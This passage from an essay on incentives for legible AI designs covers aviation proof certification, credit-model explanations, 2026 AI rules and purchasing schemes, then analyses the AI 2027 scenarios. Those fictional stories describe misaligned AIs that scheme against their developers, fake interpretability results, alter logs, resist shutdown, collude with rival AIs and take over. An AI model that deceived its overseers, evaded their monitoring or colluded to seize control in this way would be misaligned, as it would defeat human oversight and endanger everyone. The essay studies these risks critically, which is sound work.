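Under that previous version, companies struggled to get credit for proofs. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a user's complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a project that relied on proofs. Airbus, which had been moving proof tools into its engineering teams since 2001, had to get the authorities to accept proof as an alternative method. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, then made proof a recognised way to earn credit.

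At Airbus, the process for each small piece of software is as follows:

1. Before anyone writes the code, an engineer states what each function must do, as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C.
3. A proof tool tries to show that the function meets the conditions for every permitted input, and an engineer analyzes the results.

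These proofs replaced some of the tests of individual functions on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. When proofs replace tests, DO-333 requires engineers to justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. They must also show that the requirements cover all input conditions and that no output depends on data it shouldn't. A person must also look for code that serves no requirement, because any practical automated tool would miss some of it.

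Airbus still tests the assembled software because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. But Moy and Ledinot report that proof took less effort overall than the tests it replaced, largely because it made maintenance easier. They give no figures, and Moy works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools. Their other example, the business-jet maker Dassault, couldn't make that comparison because proof there supplemented an analysis that engineers had always done by hand.

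Proof has also spread slowly. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems describes those who have used it since the 1990s as "a few pioneers". According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the agency expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 provides, and in 2012 it commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

The effect on design is easier to see than the effect on cost. Engineers who want to use proof have to write software the tools can analyze, so they avoid features that make code hard to trace. At Dassault, design rules kept the possible range of each value easy to check. Tools that track those ranges then proved about 85% of a few hundred safety conditions, and theorem provers dealt with the rest.

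Even without proof, the standard favors designs that people can follow, because every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement. Nobody can say which requirement a given weight in a large neural network serves. A single input can also run every line of the program that multiplies the weights, so full code coverage reveals almost nothing about the network. The standard has no rule against neural networks, but these problems make a large one very hard to certify for a critical function.

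Certification can't make up for a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the law, requires these to be the principal reasons the lender actually used. Lenders can't just tell applicants that their score was too low, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them.

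This was easy with older scoring models, which mostly used logistic regression. Such a model in effect adds or subtracts points for each factor, so a lender can report the factors that lowered the applicant's score the most. Machine-learning models find more complicated patterns and often predict defaults better, but lenders can't identify the reasons this way.

Lenders adopted these models despite the rule. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that lenders were using them to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week. A fact sheet from the same project adds that lenders often rely on separate tools to explain the models.

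One common tool, SHAP, divides an applicant's lost points among the factors. Suppose a model takes off 20 points only if an applicant has high debt and has also changed jobs recently. Compared with an applicant to whom neither applies, SHAP assigns 10 points to each factor. A notice that lists both factors is accurate, but the applicant can't tell from it that paying off the debt would restore all 20 points, which a person reading the model itself would see at once.

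A lender that wants to hide something can give a misleading explanation, which is worse than leaving out detail. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, note that people can manipulate SHAP so that it attributes a model's decisions to harmless factors when the model relies on sensitive ones. They warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model fails under scrutiny.

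FinRegLab tested several of these tools and found that some gave reliable information about important aspects of a model, though none was best for every task. Vendors disagree about whether such tools are the right approach. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) argues against switching to "interpretable" models and for the company's own explanation method, which it has an interest in selling.

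*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a way to use an opaque model to build a readable one. A complex model trained on all the available data serves as a benchmark, SHAP ranks the factors, and the highest-ranked ones go into a simple model that makes the decisions. A lender that uses this method doesn't need to produce a separate explanation afterward.

The rule may have affected the most opaque systems more. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" for AI in some uses, such as mortgage assessment. That is consistent with FinRegLab's findings, because the scoring models it studied are much simpler than the systems behind chatbots. The duty to give reasons seems to have allowed lenders to use moderately complex models with explanations added afterwards, but discouraged them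 from using large networks. But nobody has compared this with what lenders would have done without the rule.

Like trading partners, regulators who care about outcomes may have substitutes for legibility. When FinRegLab looked for ways to reduce racial and other disparities in lending, the best methods automatically generated many alternative models and compared their results. These methods produced more accurate and fairer models than identifying the factors that caused the disparities and adjusting them one by one.

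The duty to give reasons still applies in December 2026, but the government has withdrawn its strictest guidance on it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders can't use a model too opaque to yield accurate reasons. Lenders also had to be able to validate any explanations produced after a decision, which the CFPB said may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, so lenders now have less official warning against weak explanations.

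The bureau has since changed Regulation B itself. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new version took effect on July 21, 2026 and removed the test for policies that are neutral on paper but discriminatory in effect. None of the three changes Cooley lists affects the duty to give reasons. In October, two organizations sued over the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

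From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when AI affects a decision about a customer, show all the data they used to refuse a loan, and let the customer correct mistakes, as Crosman explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Banks can meet these requirements without making the model itself any less opaque.

### What the AI rules of December 2026 reward

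The European Union's AI Act treats uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices as high-risk. Developers of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and describe the system's accuracy and limits in instructions for the organizations that use it. They must also design the system so that those organizations can interpret its output. For many high-risk uses, people affected by a significant decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

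The duty on interpreting output comes closest to rewarding a readable design, but developers can probably satisfy it with good instructions and an added explanation tool. A system whose internals anyone could follow would need the same documents and logs as an opaque one. Its developer might find them easier to produce, but that is a small reward compared with the cost of the design.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in 2026, reports that an amendment also postponed these duties, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A developer choosing a design today may well replace it before the duties apply.

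In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and note that the commitments are voluntary. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

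| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

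All of these concern organization and procedure. A company could meet every deadline with a completely opaque model, and a company with a readable model would get no credit for making it readable. The auditors might change this if they insisted on looking inside the models, or gave worse reports on models they couldn't understand. But Stan points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Charles II's accounts were also open to examination, but the examination did his lenders little good without a penalty to enforce it.

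The US government has a separate framework for the most advanced models but has kept it private. This makes it hard for developers to respond, because a company can't redesign its system to earn a reward if it doesn't know what the reviewers are looking for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resulting complaints.

The US government has treated legibility mainly as a research topic. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes a federal plan that makes interpretability a research priority and separately revises government purchasing guidelines to address political neutrality. The government was therefore willing to use its spending to influence how companies build AI, but it didn't use that spending to favor legible systems.

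### What companies bought when they could choose

Without a rule, buyers seem to care less about verifiability than about other qualities. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). The companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

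Open weights make a model partly legible. A buyer that runs the model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's word to be sure that nobody has changed it since the last test. But the buyer still can't read the model's goals.

The remaining gap was large enough to keep the argument about trust going. The chairs called the trend a security risk, even though the weights were public, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Because the chairs also wanted to promote American competitors, their report is better evidence of what companies bought than of how dangerous the models are.

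The proposed ban would exclude models based on where they come from. A Chinese developer that made its model much more readable would still be shut out, while an American developer with an opaque model would gain business. A ban based on what inspectors could verify would give both developers a reason to make their designs easier to verify.

### Ways to pay for a readable design

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a July 2026 report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for stronger incentives. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have reasons to use them. A companion report includes legibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. Sengupta and colleagues expect some of the demand to come from private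 certifiers, insurers and large customers, but acknowledge that the necessary tools and trained staff don't yet exist at scale.

Governments could reward legible systems in several ways:

| Reward | How it works | Who bears the cost | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing preference | Public agencies pay more for systems that pass a legibility test | Taxpayers | Sell agencies a readable version and everyone else an opaque one |
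| Advance purchase commitment | A government promises to buy a set amount from the first developer to reach a target | Taxpayers, but only if somebody succeeds | Tune the system to the target, or lobby for an easy one |
| Liability relief | A developer owes less if a certified system does harm | People the system harms | Get the certificate, then take more risks |
| Lighter review | Proof replaces some tests or speeds up approval | People exposed to faults that the missing tests would have found | Present a proof of a narrow claim as if it covered the whole system |
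| Access to compute or sensitive uses | Only systems that inspectors can verify may use public computing centers or control, say, a power grid | Anyone who would have benefited from a better opaque system | Put a readable program in front and let an opaque one make the decisions |

As an illustration of a purchasing preference, suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services a year. Switching to a readable design would cost it 4% of sales, or $40 million. This matches the concept layer's share of Steerling-8B, and it is near the low end of the costs estimated earlier. The government buys $200 million of the services and offers 10% more for a system that passes its legibility test:

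| | Switch everything | Build a readable version for the government only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra payment from the government | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost at 4% of the sales affected | $40 million | $8 million |
| Result before the cost of maintaining a second system | −$20 million | +$12 million |

The preference doesn't cover the cost of changing the company's main product. It would have to apply to 40% of the company's sales to do that at a 10% premium. It would cover a separate government version that costs less than $12 million a year to develop and maintain. At that price, the government would probably get a small and fairly weak model, and the company's best systems would stay opaque.

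Other gains could make up the difference. In the unfavorable case discussed earlier, deals between AI systems made legibility worth 2% of resources. If the company could charge its customers for a similar benefit to their agents, it would earn another $20 million and break even on switching everything. Purchasing could therefore make the switch worthwhile when private incentives are already close to sufficient, but not when the design needs 100 times the compute.

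An advance purchase commitment is better suited to designs that don't exist yet. Governments and the Gates Foundation used one for a pneumococcal vaccine, pledging $1.5 billion to buy doses from companies that could develop a suitable product. Trials can measure how many people a vaccine protects, so its target is fairly clear. A commitment for legible AI would need an equally good measure of legibility, and AI changes so quickly that the winning system might be obsolete by the time the government has to buy it.

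Liability relief is harder to justify. Suppose an opaque system does $50 million of harm a year and its developer pays for all of it. A readable design would reduce the harm to $40 million, and in return the developer would pay for only half. There would be fewer accidents, but the victims would bear $20 million of losses instead of none.

Aviation is a good model for lighter review. Airbus can skip a test only if it has proved what the test would check, and it still has to test the assembled software. Similarly, an AI developer that proved a limit on power use could skip the tests for power use, but not the tests for deception.

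Restricting market access can create the greatest pressure toward verifiable designs, because a company with an opaque system then loses the whole market instead of a 10% premium. The restriction works best where a small readable model is good enough, as it may be for credit scoring. If only a large network can do the job, the restriction may just prevent anyone from doing it. Inspectors would also have to check that the readable system actually makes the decisions, because companies would otherwise show them that system while using an opaque one.

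All of these rewards depend on a test that developers can't pass by imitating the outward signs of verifiability. One option is to measure how well inspectors can find problems in a system. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately introduced a problem into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

A government could use the same method to set payments. Suppose inspectors with a fixed amount of time find 40% of planted faults in an ordinary model and 65% in a readable one. The government would pay for the additional 25 percentage points, so a design that only looked readable would earn nothing. The government would have to choose new faults in secret each time, because a developer that knew them in advance could make just those faults easy to find. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones,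 especially if a system is trying to conceal them.

### Whether rules would fix a weak standard in place

Amodei opposed requiring companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, at least for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making them disclose their safety practices, including how they use such tools. He also hoped companies would invest in interpretability to win customers who need explanations, much as foreign companies accepted stricter disclosure rules to raise money in New York.

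The history of aviation software partly supports his worry. The 1992 standard relied on tests, and the industry took 19 years to replace it with one that fully recognised proof. AI methods go out of date much faster. If a government had written a legibility rule in 2024, it might have required sparse autoencoders, which lose much of the information in a network. Companies that had paid to comply and companies that sold the required tools would then have had a reason to defend the rule.

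Regulators can avoid part of this problem by specifying what a developer has to show and letting the developer choose the method. The old aviation standard allowed alternative methods, which is how Airbus got approval to use proof years before DO-333. A rule could also expire after two or three years unless regulators renewed it, and they could make the planted faults harder to find as the tools improved.

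Such rules work only if somebody can state what the system is supposed to do. Aviation regulators could judge an unfamiliar kind of evidence because Airbus had written down what each function had to compute. People can write similar requirements for a credit model or a power controller, but nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose AI agent. Rules are therefore likely to favor legible designs first in narrow uses, where readable models are already practical. The general-purpose systems that might one day merge would face much less pressure to be legible.

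## A scenario in which rival AI systems build a joint successor

Rules and customers can favor readable designs only while people still choose the designs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how people might lose that choice. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems build a joint successor much like the one Dai proposed in 2008.

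This scenario is not evidence that events will go this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they call much of it guesswork. For the happier ending, they started from an outcome in which people stay in control and looked for the most likely route to it. But because the story puts events in order, a reader can check at each step who had to be able to read what, and whether people could still have stepped in.

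### An AI that learns to read itself

By September 2027, OpenBrain's best system is Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. It does much of its thinking in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that the network passes to itself in place of written reasoning. It is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers find signs of this, but an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

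Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it secretly wants Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. At first it understands its own network no better than people do. It experiments on tiny networks, finds methods of analysis that also work on large ones, and applies them to itself. It then rewrites much of its tangled network as code. People can look at all the code, but it is too long and arcane for them to understand.

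The new design is legible to Agent-4 but not to its overseers. Agent-4 needed legibility to control what it was building, and no deal with a rival was involved. Agent-5 is also smarter than Agent-4 and cheaper to run, so *c* is negative in the earlier inequality and the redesign would be worthwhile even with nothing to gain from cooperation.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, training improves a network in small steps, so it can get stuck where no small change helps. A designer who understood the network could make a larger change. Second, networks tend to learn many special tricks where one general method would do better. A designer could, for example, build a calculator into the network instead of leaving it to learn arithmetic badly.

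Both reasons are plausible, but in experiments so far, legible designs have needed more compute. OpenAI's weight-sparse models needed at least 100 times as much as ordinary ones. Legibility brings a net saving in this scenario because the researcher is assumed to be far better than the people who ran those experiments.

### The deal between Agent-5 and its rival

In this ending, DeepCent's system is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose that America and China replace them both with a new system, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both countries to flourish. Its real goal is a compromise between the goals of the two older systems, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

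As Dai suggested, Agent-5 and its rival can check their joint successor, Consensus-1, while they build it, so they don't have to inspect each other. International monitors check whether each country is really replacing its old systems with Consensus-1. They can verify this, but they learn nothing from it about what Consensus-1 will pursue.

The story also offers an answer to the problem that either side could keep a secret reserve, which seemed to make mergers very hard to secure. Both countries replace their chips gradually, so if one breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of the other side's systems and the 30% of its own that already run Consensus-1. Either side could still hide a few data centers, but Consensus-1 would look for them, and they would be weak compared with everything else.

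This is a better safeguard than a deposit, because no outside party has to hold anything. But it protects neither side in the first weeks, when few chips run the new system, and it doesn't help if one parent has planted a flaw in Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that once anybody can reliably give a superintelligent system a chosen set of rules, giving it a treaty will be easy. That is reasonable if both parents are about equally good at checking the result, but in the story the Chinese system is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and Agent-5 is soon far beyond that. Agent-5 has already fooled people with a fake interpretability tool that passes every test and then reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless, so it might be able to fool a weaker AI as well.

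### The ending in which developers choose a readable model

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English and is not rewarded for making that reasoning look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plots before it carries them out.

The legible design is less capable at first. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The researchers then train many models, read each one's reasoning to see how its goals went wrong, and adjust the training. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the intended goals and is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October. In this story, legibility therefore delays progress by about three months.

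OpenBrain can accept the delay mainly because the US government shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American rivals and sells it most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, but the company still loses its lead over DeepCent.

The leading American model stays readable to people for only about three months. By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, which people can't read but Safer-2 can. Safer-4 follows in April, and other AIs make most of the case for trusting it.

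American diplomats then tell China that its AI is misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. Better tools for reading networks would not remove this obstacle, because the Americans lack access to the weights. The Chinese AI secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, and the two design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Safer-4 reports the real terms to the White House, but the Chinese government hears only a cover story. Around 2030, the Chinese AI helps overthrow that government.

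### The sequel with more competitors

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists shutdown.

One rival, Elaris Labs, keeps its models' reasoning in text for a few extra months to protect its reputation for reliability with customers. By August 2027 the loss of efficiency has become too large to ignore, so Elaris switches to neuralese and relies on new interpretability tools to keep the model honest.

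Agent-4, expecting OpenBrain to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which then allies with DeepCent's system, Deep-1. Thousands of copies of both work side by side throughout the company. Neither AI can read the other, but neither can seize power alone, so each has reason to keep cooperating. This mutual dependence is a fragile substitute for legibility. Leskelä points out that as the stakes of a competition rise, each side expects fewer future dealings, because eliminating the other becomes possible.

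The White House also orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other, with full access to each other's memories and logs. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has altered its logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the scientists who compare the two reports can't be sure which AI is right.

After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data center, the three AIs agree to divide up space and design a joint successor, a Consensus-1 of their own. The special chips it needs take months to make. Until it is ready, governments have to secure the deal by enforcing a treaty, shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and watching for hidden laboratories and data centers.

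| Step | What somebody had to read | Who read it | Did people hold control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-4 designs Agent-5 | Agent-4's network and Agent-5's goal | Agent-4 | Yes, but they could not follow the design |
| Agent-5 and its rival design Consensus-1 | Consensus-1's goal | Both AIs | Only in name |
| OpenBrain trains Safer-1 and Safer-2 | The models' written reasoning | OpenBrain's researchers | Yes |
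| OpenBrain trains Safer-3 | Its internal states | Safer-2 | Yes, but they relied on Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 and its rival design Consensus-1 | Consensus-1's goal | Both AIs | In America, if Safer-4 was honest; not in China |
| Agent-4 and Deep-1 join forces | Nothing | Nobody | Less than DeepCent believed |
| Three AIs design Consensus-1 | Consensus-1's goal | All three, though none was certain | The US government knew the terms and agreed to them under threat |

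Consensus-1 appears in all three endings, but this is weak evidence that rival AI systems would build a joint successor, because the same group produced both stories and the sequel's author took the idea from the original. He first tried an ending without a joint successor and then one in which the successor served many countries, and both ran into problems. He couldn't tell whether the problems reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

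### If people are still choosing the designs

Readable designs might appear while people still decide what to build. Developers, customers and regulators would then drive the selection, and deals between AIs would hardly matter. Safer-1 and Elaris's early models are examples of such designs.

In both cases, competition soon makes it hard to keep a readable model. OpenBrain keeps its model readable for a while by absorbing its American rivals, which Elaris can't do. The purchasing preferences and market restrictions discussed earlier could have a similar effect without a merger, if they covered every serious competitor.

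People would also have to choose a kind of legibility that lasts. Written reasoning makes Safer-1 and Safer-2 legible, but not the more capable design that follows. After that, people depend on a chain in which each model certifies the next. Like the chains of intermediaries discussed earlier, this one could become less reliable with every link. It could be more reliable than that if later models found earlier mistakes, or much less reliable if one dishonest model approved all its successors.

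### If AIs redesign themselves later

Leskelä considers another sequence possible, in which early advanced AIs are bad at making credible promises, perhaps even worse than people. All humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to live with one another, but two AIs trained separately may have very little in common. Later AIs might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves to be more transparent, and could then make strong commitments.

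That would leave a dangerous period in between, when AIs are powerful enough to fight but can't yet prove that they will keep the peace. The sequel's drone attack and compute shutdown fall in such a period. People may still own most of the chips and weapons then, which would give them something to bargain with, but they would no longer choose the designs. Whether the new systems are also legible to people would depend on whether the AIs have a reason to make them so.

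Agent-4's rebuilding of itself follows the sequence Leskelä describes, but for a different reason. She suggests that AIs might become transparent to gain more from trade, whereas Agent-4 wants an obedient and more capable successor. So even if future AIs are readable to each other, that would not be enough to confirm Dai's argument. Testing it would require knowing whether they gave up any capability to become readable, because only then would the gains from deals be needed to explain the change.

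Leskelä also doubts that refactoring would settle the matter. AIs with different histories would have different blind spots, and one might still hide its intentions where another can't see them, roughly as Agent-4 does with the human scientists.

### If AIs take control without trusting each other

Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, argues that AIs, which can't merge today, will get better at coordinating gradually. Power would then concentrate gradually too, and people would be able to notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. He expects people to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do, so a perfectly united coalition of AIs would be a problem only later, when people are no longer in charge. Until then, he thinks, even powerful AIs will usually find it more efficient to work within a legal system than to go to war.

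Barnett's point counts against any scenario in which separate AIs suddenly become a single agent. It is less reassuring about human control, because a group of AIs may not need much unity to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has compared advanced AIs to the Spanish conquistadors.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The next year the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, and Cortés had to leave the Aztec capital to fight it. He still took the capital in 1521, with the help of many thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs. Spain also kept Peru even though the conquerors there fought a civil war over the spoils, in which one faction executed Diego de Almagro in 1538 and Almagro's supporters murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541.

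Rival AIs might betray each other repeatedly and still leave people with nothing, because each could find human allies who fear another group of people more than they fear the AI. In the sequel, Agent-4 gains access to several countries' weapons by offering to protect them from America. It isn't legible to those governments and doesn't need to be.

The comparison has limits. Smallpox killed a great many of the people who might have resisted in Mexico, though the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, another of Kokotajlo's examples, seized ports around the Indian Ocean without such help. The conquistadors also shared a language, a religion and a king who could reward or punish them. Still, the comparison shows that the pressure toward legibility could arrive after people have lost control, when the winners start to bargain over what they have taken.

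Cooperation could also begin suddenly even if ability rises gradually. Duclaux and colleagues' simulated programs began to cooperate abruptly once transparency passed a threshold. If AIs behaved the same way, people watching for a slow increase in cooperation might get little warning.

### How long people might have

The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

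As an illustration, suppose that at the old pace AIs would begin to direct their own design in six years. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included:

| Speed-up | Years left, if the pace stays constant |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 |

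The pace may increase, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a much shorter window in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculate that AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. In *AI 2027*, people have their last real chance to keep control three months after that point. If the same gap held, people might have about a year from now,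 or slightly more.

These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised the figure to about 75%. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as November's. METR's report was the main reason for the change, so the forecast is largely inferred from the same evidence and shares its uncertainty. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the same report, that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

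In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly because people and organizations need time to adopt new technology. If they are right, institutions could have many years to demand readable designs. METR's result doesn't refute their argument, because it measures how fast models improve, not how fast people adopt them.

Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and armies. It is weaker for AI companies, which adopt new AI fastest and also choose its designs. Inside a few laboratories, people could lose their say over how AI works while most of the economy had barely changed. There might be no clear signal when this happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that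 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Faster research could also produce readable designs sooner. Suppose that at the old pace, readable designs and self-directed AI were each three years away. If AI doubled the speed of research on both, both would arrive in a year and a half. If it doubled the speed of research on self-directed AI but sped up research on readable designs only 1.4-fold, readable designs would arrive almost eight months after self-directed AI.

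Legibility research may well gain less from AI, because AI helps most where a computer can score the result. An agent can shrink the circuits in a weight-sparse model and measure its progress on its own, but somebody still has to judge whether a person could understand them. Researchers could narrow the gap by agreeing on better tests now, such as how many planted faults an inspector finds in a fixed time. OpenBrain's switch to Safer-1 takes only weeks because researchers had already explored how to keep written reasoning honest. A company without that groundwork would have had to start it with DeepCent only two months behind.
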